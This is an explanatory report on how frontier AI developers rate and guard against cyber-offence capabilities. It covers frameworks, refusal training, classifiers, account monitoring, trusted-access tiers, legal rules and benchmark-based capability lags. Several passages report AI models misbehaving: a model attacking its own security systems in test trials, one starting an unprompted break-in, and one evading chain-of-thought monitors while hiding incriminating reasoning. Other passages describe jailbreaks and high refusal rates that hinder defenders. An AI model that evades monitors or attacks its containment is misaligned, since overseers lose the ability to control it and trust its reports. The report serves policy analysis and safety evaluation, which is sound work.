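
- In Cyber 1, AI makes it much cheaper or easier to carry out an attack that causes mass casualties or significant financial loss. The target has the security that is typical of its kind, and the attacker might hold a company to ransom or steal its most valuable secrets.
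- In Cyber 2, AI finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular software, of a kind that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find.
- In Cyber 3, AI enables fraud, extortion and scams on a far larger scale, for instance by running tens of thousands of realistic fake accounts.

Meta rates a model "high" if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any of these scenarios. A model is "critical" if continued development alone could do so, or if its release could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned form of release. All other models are "moderate or lower". The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the level.

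Meta's framework looks misleadingly similar to OpenAI's. Both companies use nearly the same criteria to choose which harms to track, and both use the words "high" and "critical". But OpenAI's Critical rating depends only on a model's ability, while one route to Meta's "critical" depends on whether safeguards would work. The same model might be "high" if closed but "critical" if released with open weights, because Meta could no longer monitor it. Meta's cyber rating also covers scams, whereas OpenAI's two definitions are about breaking into systems.

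Meta has softened the labels for its risk levels. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarised the previous version as "release" for moderate models, "do not release" for high ones and "stop development" for critical ones. In version 2, the corresponding labels are "deploy", "deploy with mitigations" and "develop with mitigations".

In Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Meta's first Muse Spark model solved, at least once, four of six hard or expert-level exercises testing isolated skills, but it did not complete any long attack scenario. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) covers a more capable successor. Meta could not rule out that this model posed "high" cybersecurity risk without safeguards. With safeguards, it put the remaining risk at "moderate or lower" and released the model.

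Meta is slightly inconsistent about how strong that finding is. It uses the cautious wording in most of the report, but in one passage it states that the model "demonstrated capabilities" matching the high threshold. As with OpenAI's first High rating, the difference didn't change the practical result, because Meta added the safeguards.

### Chinese developers

METR's list of published frameworks doesn't include Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba, four of the main Chinese developers of open-weight models. It does cover companies outside the United States, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The list predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, so it would omit any newer policy. A company can test its models for dangerous abilities without publishing a framework, but unless it publishes a threshold, outsiders can't predict what level of cyber skill, if any,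 would make it withhold a model.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, published a risk management framework for AI developers in general that covers cyber offence. It sets "red lines" for outcomes that developers must not allow and "yellow lines" for early warning signs. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a red line, the developer should halt development or deployment. None of the models the laboratory tested at the time had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence.

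This proposal is closer to OpenAI's two levels than Google's single level is, but developers can ignore it without breaking a promise. The early warning is especially valuable for open-weight models, because a developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded.

### The frameworks side by side

| Developer | Cyber level | What the evidence must show | Who decides | Model rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
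| OpenAI | High | Automated operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI | Critical | Zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or new attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, without human help | As above | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | None in the Responsible Scaling Policy; tiers in the compliance framework | No cyber criterion in the policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None under the policy |
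| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | An unnamed "governance function" | None named in the framework |
| Meta | High | Release could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Muse Spark 1.1, not ruled out before safeguards |
| Meta | Critical | Development could do so, or release could uniquely enable a scenario and safeguards would not suffice | As above | None named in the framework |

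### One break-in, graded by each framework

On AISI's older cyber range, Mythos Preview passed a test roughly equivalent to reliably breaking into a small company's weakly defended, unmonitored network and reaching the final target without human help.

OpenAI would probably treat the model as High, though the test alone wouldn't prove that it meets the definition. The definition refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, and a weakly defended network is hardly one. But a model that can break into such a network might also succeed against a better-defended one, and OpenAI has applied High safeguards when it couldn't rule that level out. The result would fall far short of Critical.

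Meta could reach a "high" rating more directly. Its Cyber 1 scenario only requires the target to have security typical of its type, and many small companies have weak defences. Meta also gives holding a company to ransom as an example. However, the loss to one small company arguably isn't catastrophic, and Meta's list of relevant abilities mentions hardened, enterprise-scale networks and avoiding detection. Meta would most likely say that it couldn't rule out "high".

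Google's answer is the hardest to predict. The break-in itself would not cause harm on a severe scale, so the company would have to estimate what else the model makes possible. If the same skills worked on hospitals or on a supplier to thousands of businesses, the model might reach the level. Google would very likely at least examine the model more closely after such a result.

Anthropic would not give the model a cyber grade under its main policy, but it treated Mythos Preview, which had this ability, more strictly than OpenAI's framework requires for a model rated High.

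METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, defines a cyber tier in more measurable terms. A model reaches the tier if it can solve, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. If experts typically needed ten hours for the small-company network and the model succeeded in six runs out of ten, it would meet that standard on this exercise, and anyone with access to the test could check the result. But hours of expert work are a poor measure of damage, because a puzzle can take a long time to solve and still be useless to a criminal. METR presents the tier as a sample, not a recommendation.

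### Whether one company's "high" matches another's

The companies measure their models against different baselines. OpenAI uses the harm that was possible with the tools of 2021, Google uses a world without generative AI, and Meta uses what attackers could do without frontier AI. These baselines are fairly similar today, but they would lead to different ratings if they changed as technology spread.

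A draft scale from Anthropic shows how large that effect can be. It grades jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, by how much they add to what is already available. In one example, described by IT Brief New Zealand, a model that identified the Log4Shell software flaw before it was public would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it now would give them nothing because ordinary scanners can do the same. On a moving baseline like this, a model's rating would fall as competitors caught up, even if the model had not changed.

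Test results give a more direct reason for caution. Meta ran several cyber tests on Muse Spark 1.1 and on two competitors' models, counting only success on the first attempt:

| Test | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (capture-the-flag) | 92.9% | 100% | 95.0% |
| CyberGym (known flaws in real software) | 59.0% | 81.8% | 78.8% |
| ExploitGym (building working exploits) | 0.8% | 14.8% | – |
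| CyScenarioBench (long attacks with many stages) | 0.5% | 26.0% | 16.6% |

The three models score similarly on capture-the-flag challenges but very differently on long attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded about 33 times as often as Muse Spark 1.1 on the long attacks, yet Anthropic's main policy has no risk level for cyber capabilities, while Meta could not rule out "high" for its weaker model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, averaged 27% on CyScenarioBench when Irregular tested it. The exact ratios are unreliable because a score of 0.5% reflects very few successes and Irregular's set-up may have differed from Meta's. But differences in set-up are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

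Meta may have been more cautious, or it may have given more weight to shorter tasks or to scams, which its framework counts but these four tests don't measure. Either explanation would justify Meta's rating without implying that Muse Spark 1.1 can do what Sol can.

Ratings that companies publish after adding safeguards are even easier to misread. Meta's "moderate or lower" rating for Muse Spark 1.1 describes the risk that remains with safeguards in place, while OpenAI's High rating for Sol describes the model's ability without them. The two ratings therefore don't show that Meta's framework put its model a level below OpenAI's. Before safeguards, both companies had identified a possible or actual "high".

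A developer's cyber risk rating is therefore useful mainly for predicting what that developer will do next. It can't show that a competitor has caught up. Testing whether one has done so requires giving both models the same tasks, tools and computing budget, with their safeguards off.

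## What a high rating requires of the developer

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must protect any model it rates High for cybersecurity against theft. It needs safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to customers, and safeguards against the model doing harm on its own before it uses the model on a large scale internally. OpenAI should also contribute to better policies and tools for cyberdefence. Anthropic's main policy has no such requirements for a model with strong cyber skills, but the company has chosen to build much the same safeguards.

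### From rating to release

OpenAI first works out how the model could cause severe harm if released as planned. For each route to harm, staff choose safeguards, decide how to measure whether they work, and set a score the safeguards must reach. They record the results and the risk that would remain in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend the release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. Company leadership makes the decision, as it does for the rating.

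For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI examined three possible catastrophes: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. It assessed how far Astra would reduce the skill, time and money each attack takes. It also considered attacks the model might start without being told to, as had already happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

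The framework lets a developer argue in three ways that misuse is under control: users can't get dangerous help from the model, monitoring will stop them before they do severe harm, or the people with access are trustworthy. A strong argument of one kind can make up for a weak one of another. A developer that opens a model to everyone has to rely on refusals and monitoring, but it can relax both for a power-grid operator whose staff it has vetted.

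### How the safeguards work and where they fail

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, so during use this safeguard can rely only on information in the conversation. OpenAI tested it alone, using cyber prompts that other AI models had written to trick earlier OpenAI models. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker with 20 prompts would still get at least one through about 83% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, because a model that resists one trick tends to resist similar ones.

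A harder problem is that the same request can be innocent or criminal. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code", when the code may belong to somebody else. An attacker can also divide a break-in into steps that each look harmless and spread them over several conversations.

Classifiers are separate AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI uses two in sequence. A fast one checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject. If it does, a slower one identifies what kind of threat the answer poses and blocks the answer if necessary. For higher-risk uses, another detector monitors patterns in Astra's internal calculations as the model writes, and can hold back the answer while a further system checks it.

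Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. If a classifier scored each request for danger from 0 to 100, blocking everything above 40 instead of 80 would mean a disguised attack had to look much more innocent to get through, but it would also stop more programmers doing ordinary work.

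The margin also makes minor jailbreaks less useful, because they only get answers that the classifier would have blocked as a precaution. A universal jailbreak is much more serious because it unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. OpenAI used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 23 years. Its searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI still expects any model of this kind to have some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

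Account monitoring tracks what a customer does over time. When an account passes a set level of risk, an automated system reviews it, and sometimes a person does too. OpenAI may then apply stricter refusals, ask the user to apply for trusted access, remove advanced features or close the account. This can catch an attacker who divided a break-in into harmless-looking steps, if OpenAI can trace the steps to the same account. It will also catch some defenders, and OpenAI calls it a "coarse tool".

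Identity checks connect an account to a real person or organisation, which makes it harder for someone to return under a new name after a ban. They can't show what a verified person will do, and a thief who takes over a trusted account gets its privileges. To make such thefts harder, OpenAI requires individuals in its access programme to use a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Legitimate users can also lose access. OpenAI has apologised for its own error, which forced some people to verify their identity again with no guarantee of regaining access.

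None of these safeguards would constrain a thief who copied the model's weights, or parameters. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra, limits which staff can open them and restricts what data can leave its network. The framework lists sensible practices for protecting any High model, such as outside audits and several approvals for critical changes. But it doesn't specify how capable a thief the company must be able to stop, whereas Google at least recommends a level on RAND's scale. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that nobody can evaluate a company's security from principles this general.

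Limits on internal use address what the model might do before release. OpenAI monitors its most capable models when they use tools in training and tests, and has extended this to all tool use by Astra. It estimates that monitored work needs about 20% more computing power. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

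An hour is much less than the five hours or more that GPT-6.2 Astra needed to take over AISI's Zero Energy network. But Mythos wrote an exploit for a known Windows flaw in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

The monitors partly depend on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this reasoning is a less reliable guide to Astra than it was to Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall.

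### Trusted Access for Cyber

On 5 February 2026, the day it released its first High model, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber along with $10 million in credits for defensive work. Under the program, OpenAI gives people more help with cybersecurity once it has checked who they are and why they need it. In April it added higher tiers and a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's narrower approach to Mythos Preview.

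The programme is now also called Daybreak. OpenAI offers the following levels of access:

| Access | Who can have it | Typical work | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Specialised cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any eligible customer | Code review and patching | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Standard safeguards | None |
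| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Blue users do get fewer refusals on some less capable models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, Sol completed 5% of tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a flaw is real) under standard safeguards and 90% with Blue access. For simulated attacks that a system's owner has authorised, the completion rate rose from 8% to 66%.

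To get access, an individual must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, prove their identity and own a compatible security key. OpenAI can still refuse the application, and a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee approval. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They can't resell the access or build it into a product for their customers. Approved users still get the standard refusals until someone turns the access on.

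### Project Glasswing and the programme that followed

Anthropic began with a much shorter list, giving Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each on average. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

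The company also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. It promised a public report within 90 days, and partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could. On 2 June it opened the project to 150 more organisations in sectors such as power, water and healthcare, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports.

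Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for access to Mythos models through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Existing Glasswing members are moving to its top tier.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, finding and checking flaws | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Two days |
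| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but now taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, but the safeguards differ by tier. Anthropic reviews each Specialized Access application with the US government. It normally requires users to let it retain their data to check for misuse. It bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in every tier. From 15 December, organisations with Defense Access must also use phishing-resistant logins and stop using long-lived access keys.

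Anthropic has relaxed its restrictions a great deal since April, when only about 50 organisations had a Mythos model. By October, an independent researcher with a paid account and a passport could apply for a newer one and might get an answer in two days. OpenAI is now stricter with individuals, since it reduces refusals on its Astra models only for organisations with Red access. It may have good reason, because both Astra models broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, and Mythos 5 did not.

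### How Mythos-class models reached the public

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Fable 5 differs from the restricted Mythos 5 only in its safeguards. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on those safeguards.

Fable 5 had a much larger safety margin than any earlier Anthropic model. When its classifiers blocked a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, so a programmer could keep working, but without Fable 5's help on that task. Public users got most of Mythos's general ability and, if the safeguards held, little of its ability to attack computers.

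The government interrupted this release after three days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. By 1 September the company had released an improved version, Fable 5.1, to the public but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### What Critical adds

Axios described Critical in 2025 as the level at which models are unsafe to release, but OpenAI released Astra after rating it Critical. These two statements can't both be right if Axios meant that the framework bans releasing such models.

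OpenAI's framework does not ban the release of models rated Critical. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend releasing a High or Critical model if it is satisfied with the safeguards. Axios's description is reasonable for a Critical model without safeguards, but OpenAI was free to release one that had them.

It is less clear that OpenAI followed the rule on development. The framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. OpenAI had specified none when it published the framework in April 2025, and the appendix gives examples only for High.

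When OpenAI couldn't rule out a Critical rating in August 2026, it paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls, and OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating.

There are two plausible ways to reconcile this with the framework. The duty to halt may apply only once OpenAI has concluded that a model is Critical, in which case the August finding didn't trigger it. But that reading would let a company keep developing a dangerous model by taking longer to rate it. Alternatively, the new security requirements may themselves have been the missing standard. This is hard to check, because OpenAI's public summary describes Astra's safeguards and test results but doesn't set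 out a general standard that the next Critical model must meet.

The rating led OpenAI to require that Astra-class models pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, before staff can use them. OpenAI then restricts internal use for an initial period. In one test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of trials, and Astra never did.

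OpenAI also monitors Astra for unauthorised actions when customers use it with tools. The monitor runs alongside the model, so Astra can do something harmful before the monitor intervenes. Some API requests have no lasting identifier, and for these the monitor can raise an alert but can't connect the steps or pause the conversation.

OpenAI held back Astra's strongest cyber functions from most customers. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the first testers with full access included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name the organisations. OpenAI said Daybreak Blue users would be next, and it published results showing that Astra with Blue access completed 92% of tasks requiring a proof-of-concept exploit, up from 2.4% under standard safeguards. But under the current terms, Blue users still get Astra with its standard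 safeguards, which OpenAI says it is working to change.

### Which duties are legal

No law requires a company to rate a model High or Critical, but California and the European Union require large developers to manage severe risks. In June 2026, the US government restricted two models.

| Rule | Dates | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks; report critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation |
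| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | For the most capable models, assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US export-control directive | Issued 12 June 2026, lifted 30 June | Keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not published; export-control law generally allows criminal fines of $1 million and 20 years in prison |

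Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework, which makes some voluntary promises legally binding. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, far below OpenAI's standard of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. But the law's cyberattack clause covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It may not cover a criminal who directs a model through a break-in, which is much of what the companies' safeguards are meant to prevent.

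Companies can also choose which promises go into the legal document. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements. If the company broke a promise that was only in the Preparedness Framework, California might have no grounds to fine it under that part of the law. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its main policy.

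The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a developer can follow it to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding. The code names cyber offence as one of the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. The European penalty could be much larger than California's. At 3% of annual revenue, it would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

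### The June 2026 order

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used national-security export controls to stop Anthropic giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). This was the strictest legal intervention of the year, and it was unrelated to any safety framework. The directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

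The Record's *Anthropic says US government forced it to disable cybersecurity AI models* notes that this appeared to be the first use of such powers against AI models rather than chips or other hardware. The government has not published the directive. Anthropic said at the time that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

Anthropic says the cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. It also says that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic has a strong interest in getting its product back, but its claim is specific enough for others to test.

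Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government lifted them after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic has said it will give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them about significant jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research.

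These are promises by one company, and no published rule extends them to its competitors. A separate executive order of 2 June set up a clearinghouse through which government agencies share information about software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has said it will take part.

Anthropic also objected to the directive on principle. It supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process based on technical facts. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. That argument is persuasive as long as no developer can rule out jailbreaks, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims it can. The government hasn't published its case, so that case is harder to judge.

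### The costs, and how the labs answer them

These safeguards also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI responded by giving vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of Sol. Three weeks later, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and could interrupt long tasks not obviously related to cybersecurity.

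Both companies mainly respond by offering verified access, which moves some of the work to the defender. A hospital's security team has to apply, prove its identity, meet the security conditions and possibly let the developer keep its data. Its requests may still be refused after approval. These requirements are reasonable for a team that tests systems every week, but a small organisation that needs help during its first serious attack may not have applied in time.

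The developers can also withdraw the access or lose the ability to provide it. Anthropic suspended its models in June, which caused frustration across the cyber and technology sectors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

Selective access also helps some companies compete against others. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models is now a source of advantage in the security business, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. The security vendors Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the first Glasswing partners, so they could learn from Mythos Preview months before most of their competitors.

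Anthropic argued in its defence that its partners' systems make up a very large part of what attackers can target, and that the whole industry would benefit from what the partners learned. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. Opening the programme to applications has since made it fairer, though established firms still have an easier route. A security-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work.

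The two companies can't restrict a competitor's open-weight model. On 9 December, Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that the downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new cyber ranges. Kimi refused none of AISI's tasks, and the testers didn't have to jailbreak or modify it. Someone turned down by Anthropic's verification programme could download Kimi instead.

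OpenAI predicted in February that many models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. It concluded that defenders should get its best models first. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Such a law could discourage future releases, but it would come after Kimi's release.

OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its own safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, conclude that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. To avoid a race to the bottom, it would also have to remain more protective than the competitor. This last condition constrains OpenAI if the competitor runs a closed model with its own safeguards, but almost any safeguard would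 satisfy it if the competitor's model is open-weight and refuses nothing.

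## How a capability gap is measured in months

To measure how far one AI model trails another, testers give both the same tests. They find the earliest leading model that scored as high as the follower, and the lag is the number of months between the two releases. A new model with a four-month lag can do what the best model could do four months earlier. Matching what the best model can do now may take more or less than four months.

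### One model with two lags

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, applies this method to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February. On simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore 4.3 months behind on short tasks and 6.7 months behind on simulated networks, which AISI rounded to "4 to 7 months".

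Each short task tests a particular skill, such as attacking a web application or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks to compare new models with old ones. It considers 18 of them suitable for people with a technical background but little knowledge of cybersecurity, 25 for those with one to three years' experience, 19 for those with three to ten years and 8 for those with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 at all four levels, although the eight hardest tasks are too few to reveal a modest difference at that level.

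The best known of AISI's simulated networks is The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview was the first to complete. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. There are no active defenders and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI runs each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and averages the number of steps completed.

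GLM-5.2 progressed much like Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The step counts don't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI treats the result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges, though a range is closer to a real break-in. The seven-month figure is probably more relevant to attacks that run unattended, while the four-month figure is more relevant to a skilled criminal who gives the model one small job at a time.

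ExploitBench tests a different part of an attack, exploiting a flaw that has already been found. Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a description of a flaw and earns credit for each of 16 stages it completes on the way to running an attacker's code.

Scores that give partial credit can hide differences in how often models finish an exploit. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% and a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, 32%. Yet Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20. An analyst who counts stages could therefore report a much shorter lag than one who counts finished exploits from the same test runs.

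The lag can also depend on which release date is used. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October 2026 and its weights followed in November, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), so its lag is about a month longer as an open-weight model than as a product. A competitor's lag behind Mythos is two months shorter if measured from the public release in June instead of the restricted one in April.

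### Putting many tests on one scale

CAISI and Epoch AI combine the results of many tests using an approach based on item response theory, a statistical method that examiners developed to compare students. The method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. A student gets more credit for solving a question that most others fail. Here the students are AI models, and the questions are tasks or whole tests.

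CAISI published its formula in May 2026 with an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. The probability p that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of succeeding. The function σ keeps the probability between 0 and 1, however large the difference between them.

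CAISI then converts ability into points, like chess ratings. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1, so a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 and succeeds about 91% of the time. On a harder task, which the first model solves 10% of the time, the stronger one succeeds about 53% of the time. The same 400 points can mean quite different gaps in percentages, depending on the difficulty of the task.

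On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Opus 4.6 had about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task, and GPT-5.5 had about 14 times. CAISI plots such scores against release dates to find when the leading American models reached the follower's level. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly level with GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

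The eight-month lag is an overall figure for five fields that CAISI weighted equally, including mathematics and natural science, not a figure for cybersecurity alone. The cybersecurity score came from a single set of capture-the-flag challenges. The distinction also matters for GLM-5.2, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found level with Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity but only with the older GPT-5.2 overall.

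| Test of GLM-5.2 | Comparable model | That model's release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6.7 months |

Epoch AI's scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses a model's overall score on each test instead of its result on each task. The formula has one more term:

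predicted score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α measures how quickly scores rise as models improve. If all the tasks in a test are about equally hard, α is large, and models soon go from failing nearly everything to solving nearly everything. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The general index contains almost no cyber tests, so Epoch AI built a separate Cyber ECI. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI first analyses 34 cyber tests together with the general ones to estimate every test's difficulty and slope. It then keeps those estimates fixed and recalculates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone. The October 2026 estimate in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is based on this index.

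The Cyber ECI can show that one model has jumped ahead in cybersecurity, but not whether AI is improving faster at hacking than at mathematics, because Epoch AI scales each specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one.

Both scales reduce a model's capability to one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, acknowledges that a single number can't cleanly capture what a model can do, and gives simplicity as the main reason for using one. GLM-5.2, for example, was stronger on short tasks than on long attacks, a difference that a single number hides. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raise the concern that AI test results often don't resemble the human exam results for which statisticians designed the standard methods. CAISI's DeepSeek analysis, for instance, covered 35 models,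 far fewer than the students who sit a typical national exam.

The measured gap also depends on the definition of a match. For its general index, Epoch AI took each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, identified the best open-weight model available, and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that model. It counted the open-weight model as a match if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data, and the average gap was four months. When Epoch AI instead required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher than the leading model's, the gap grew to six months.

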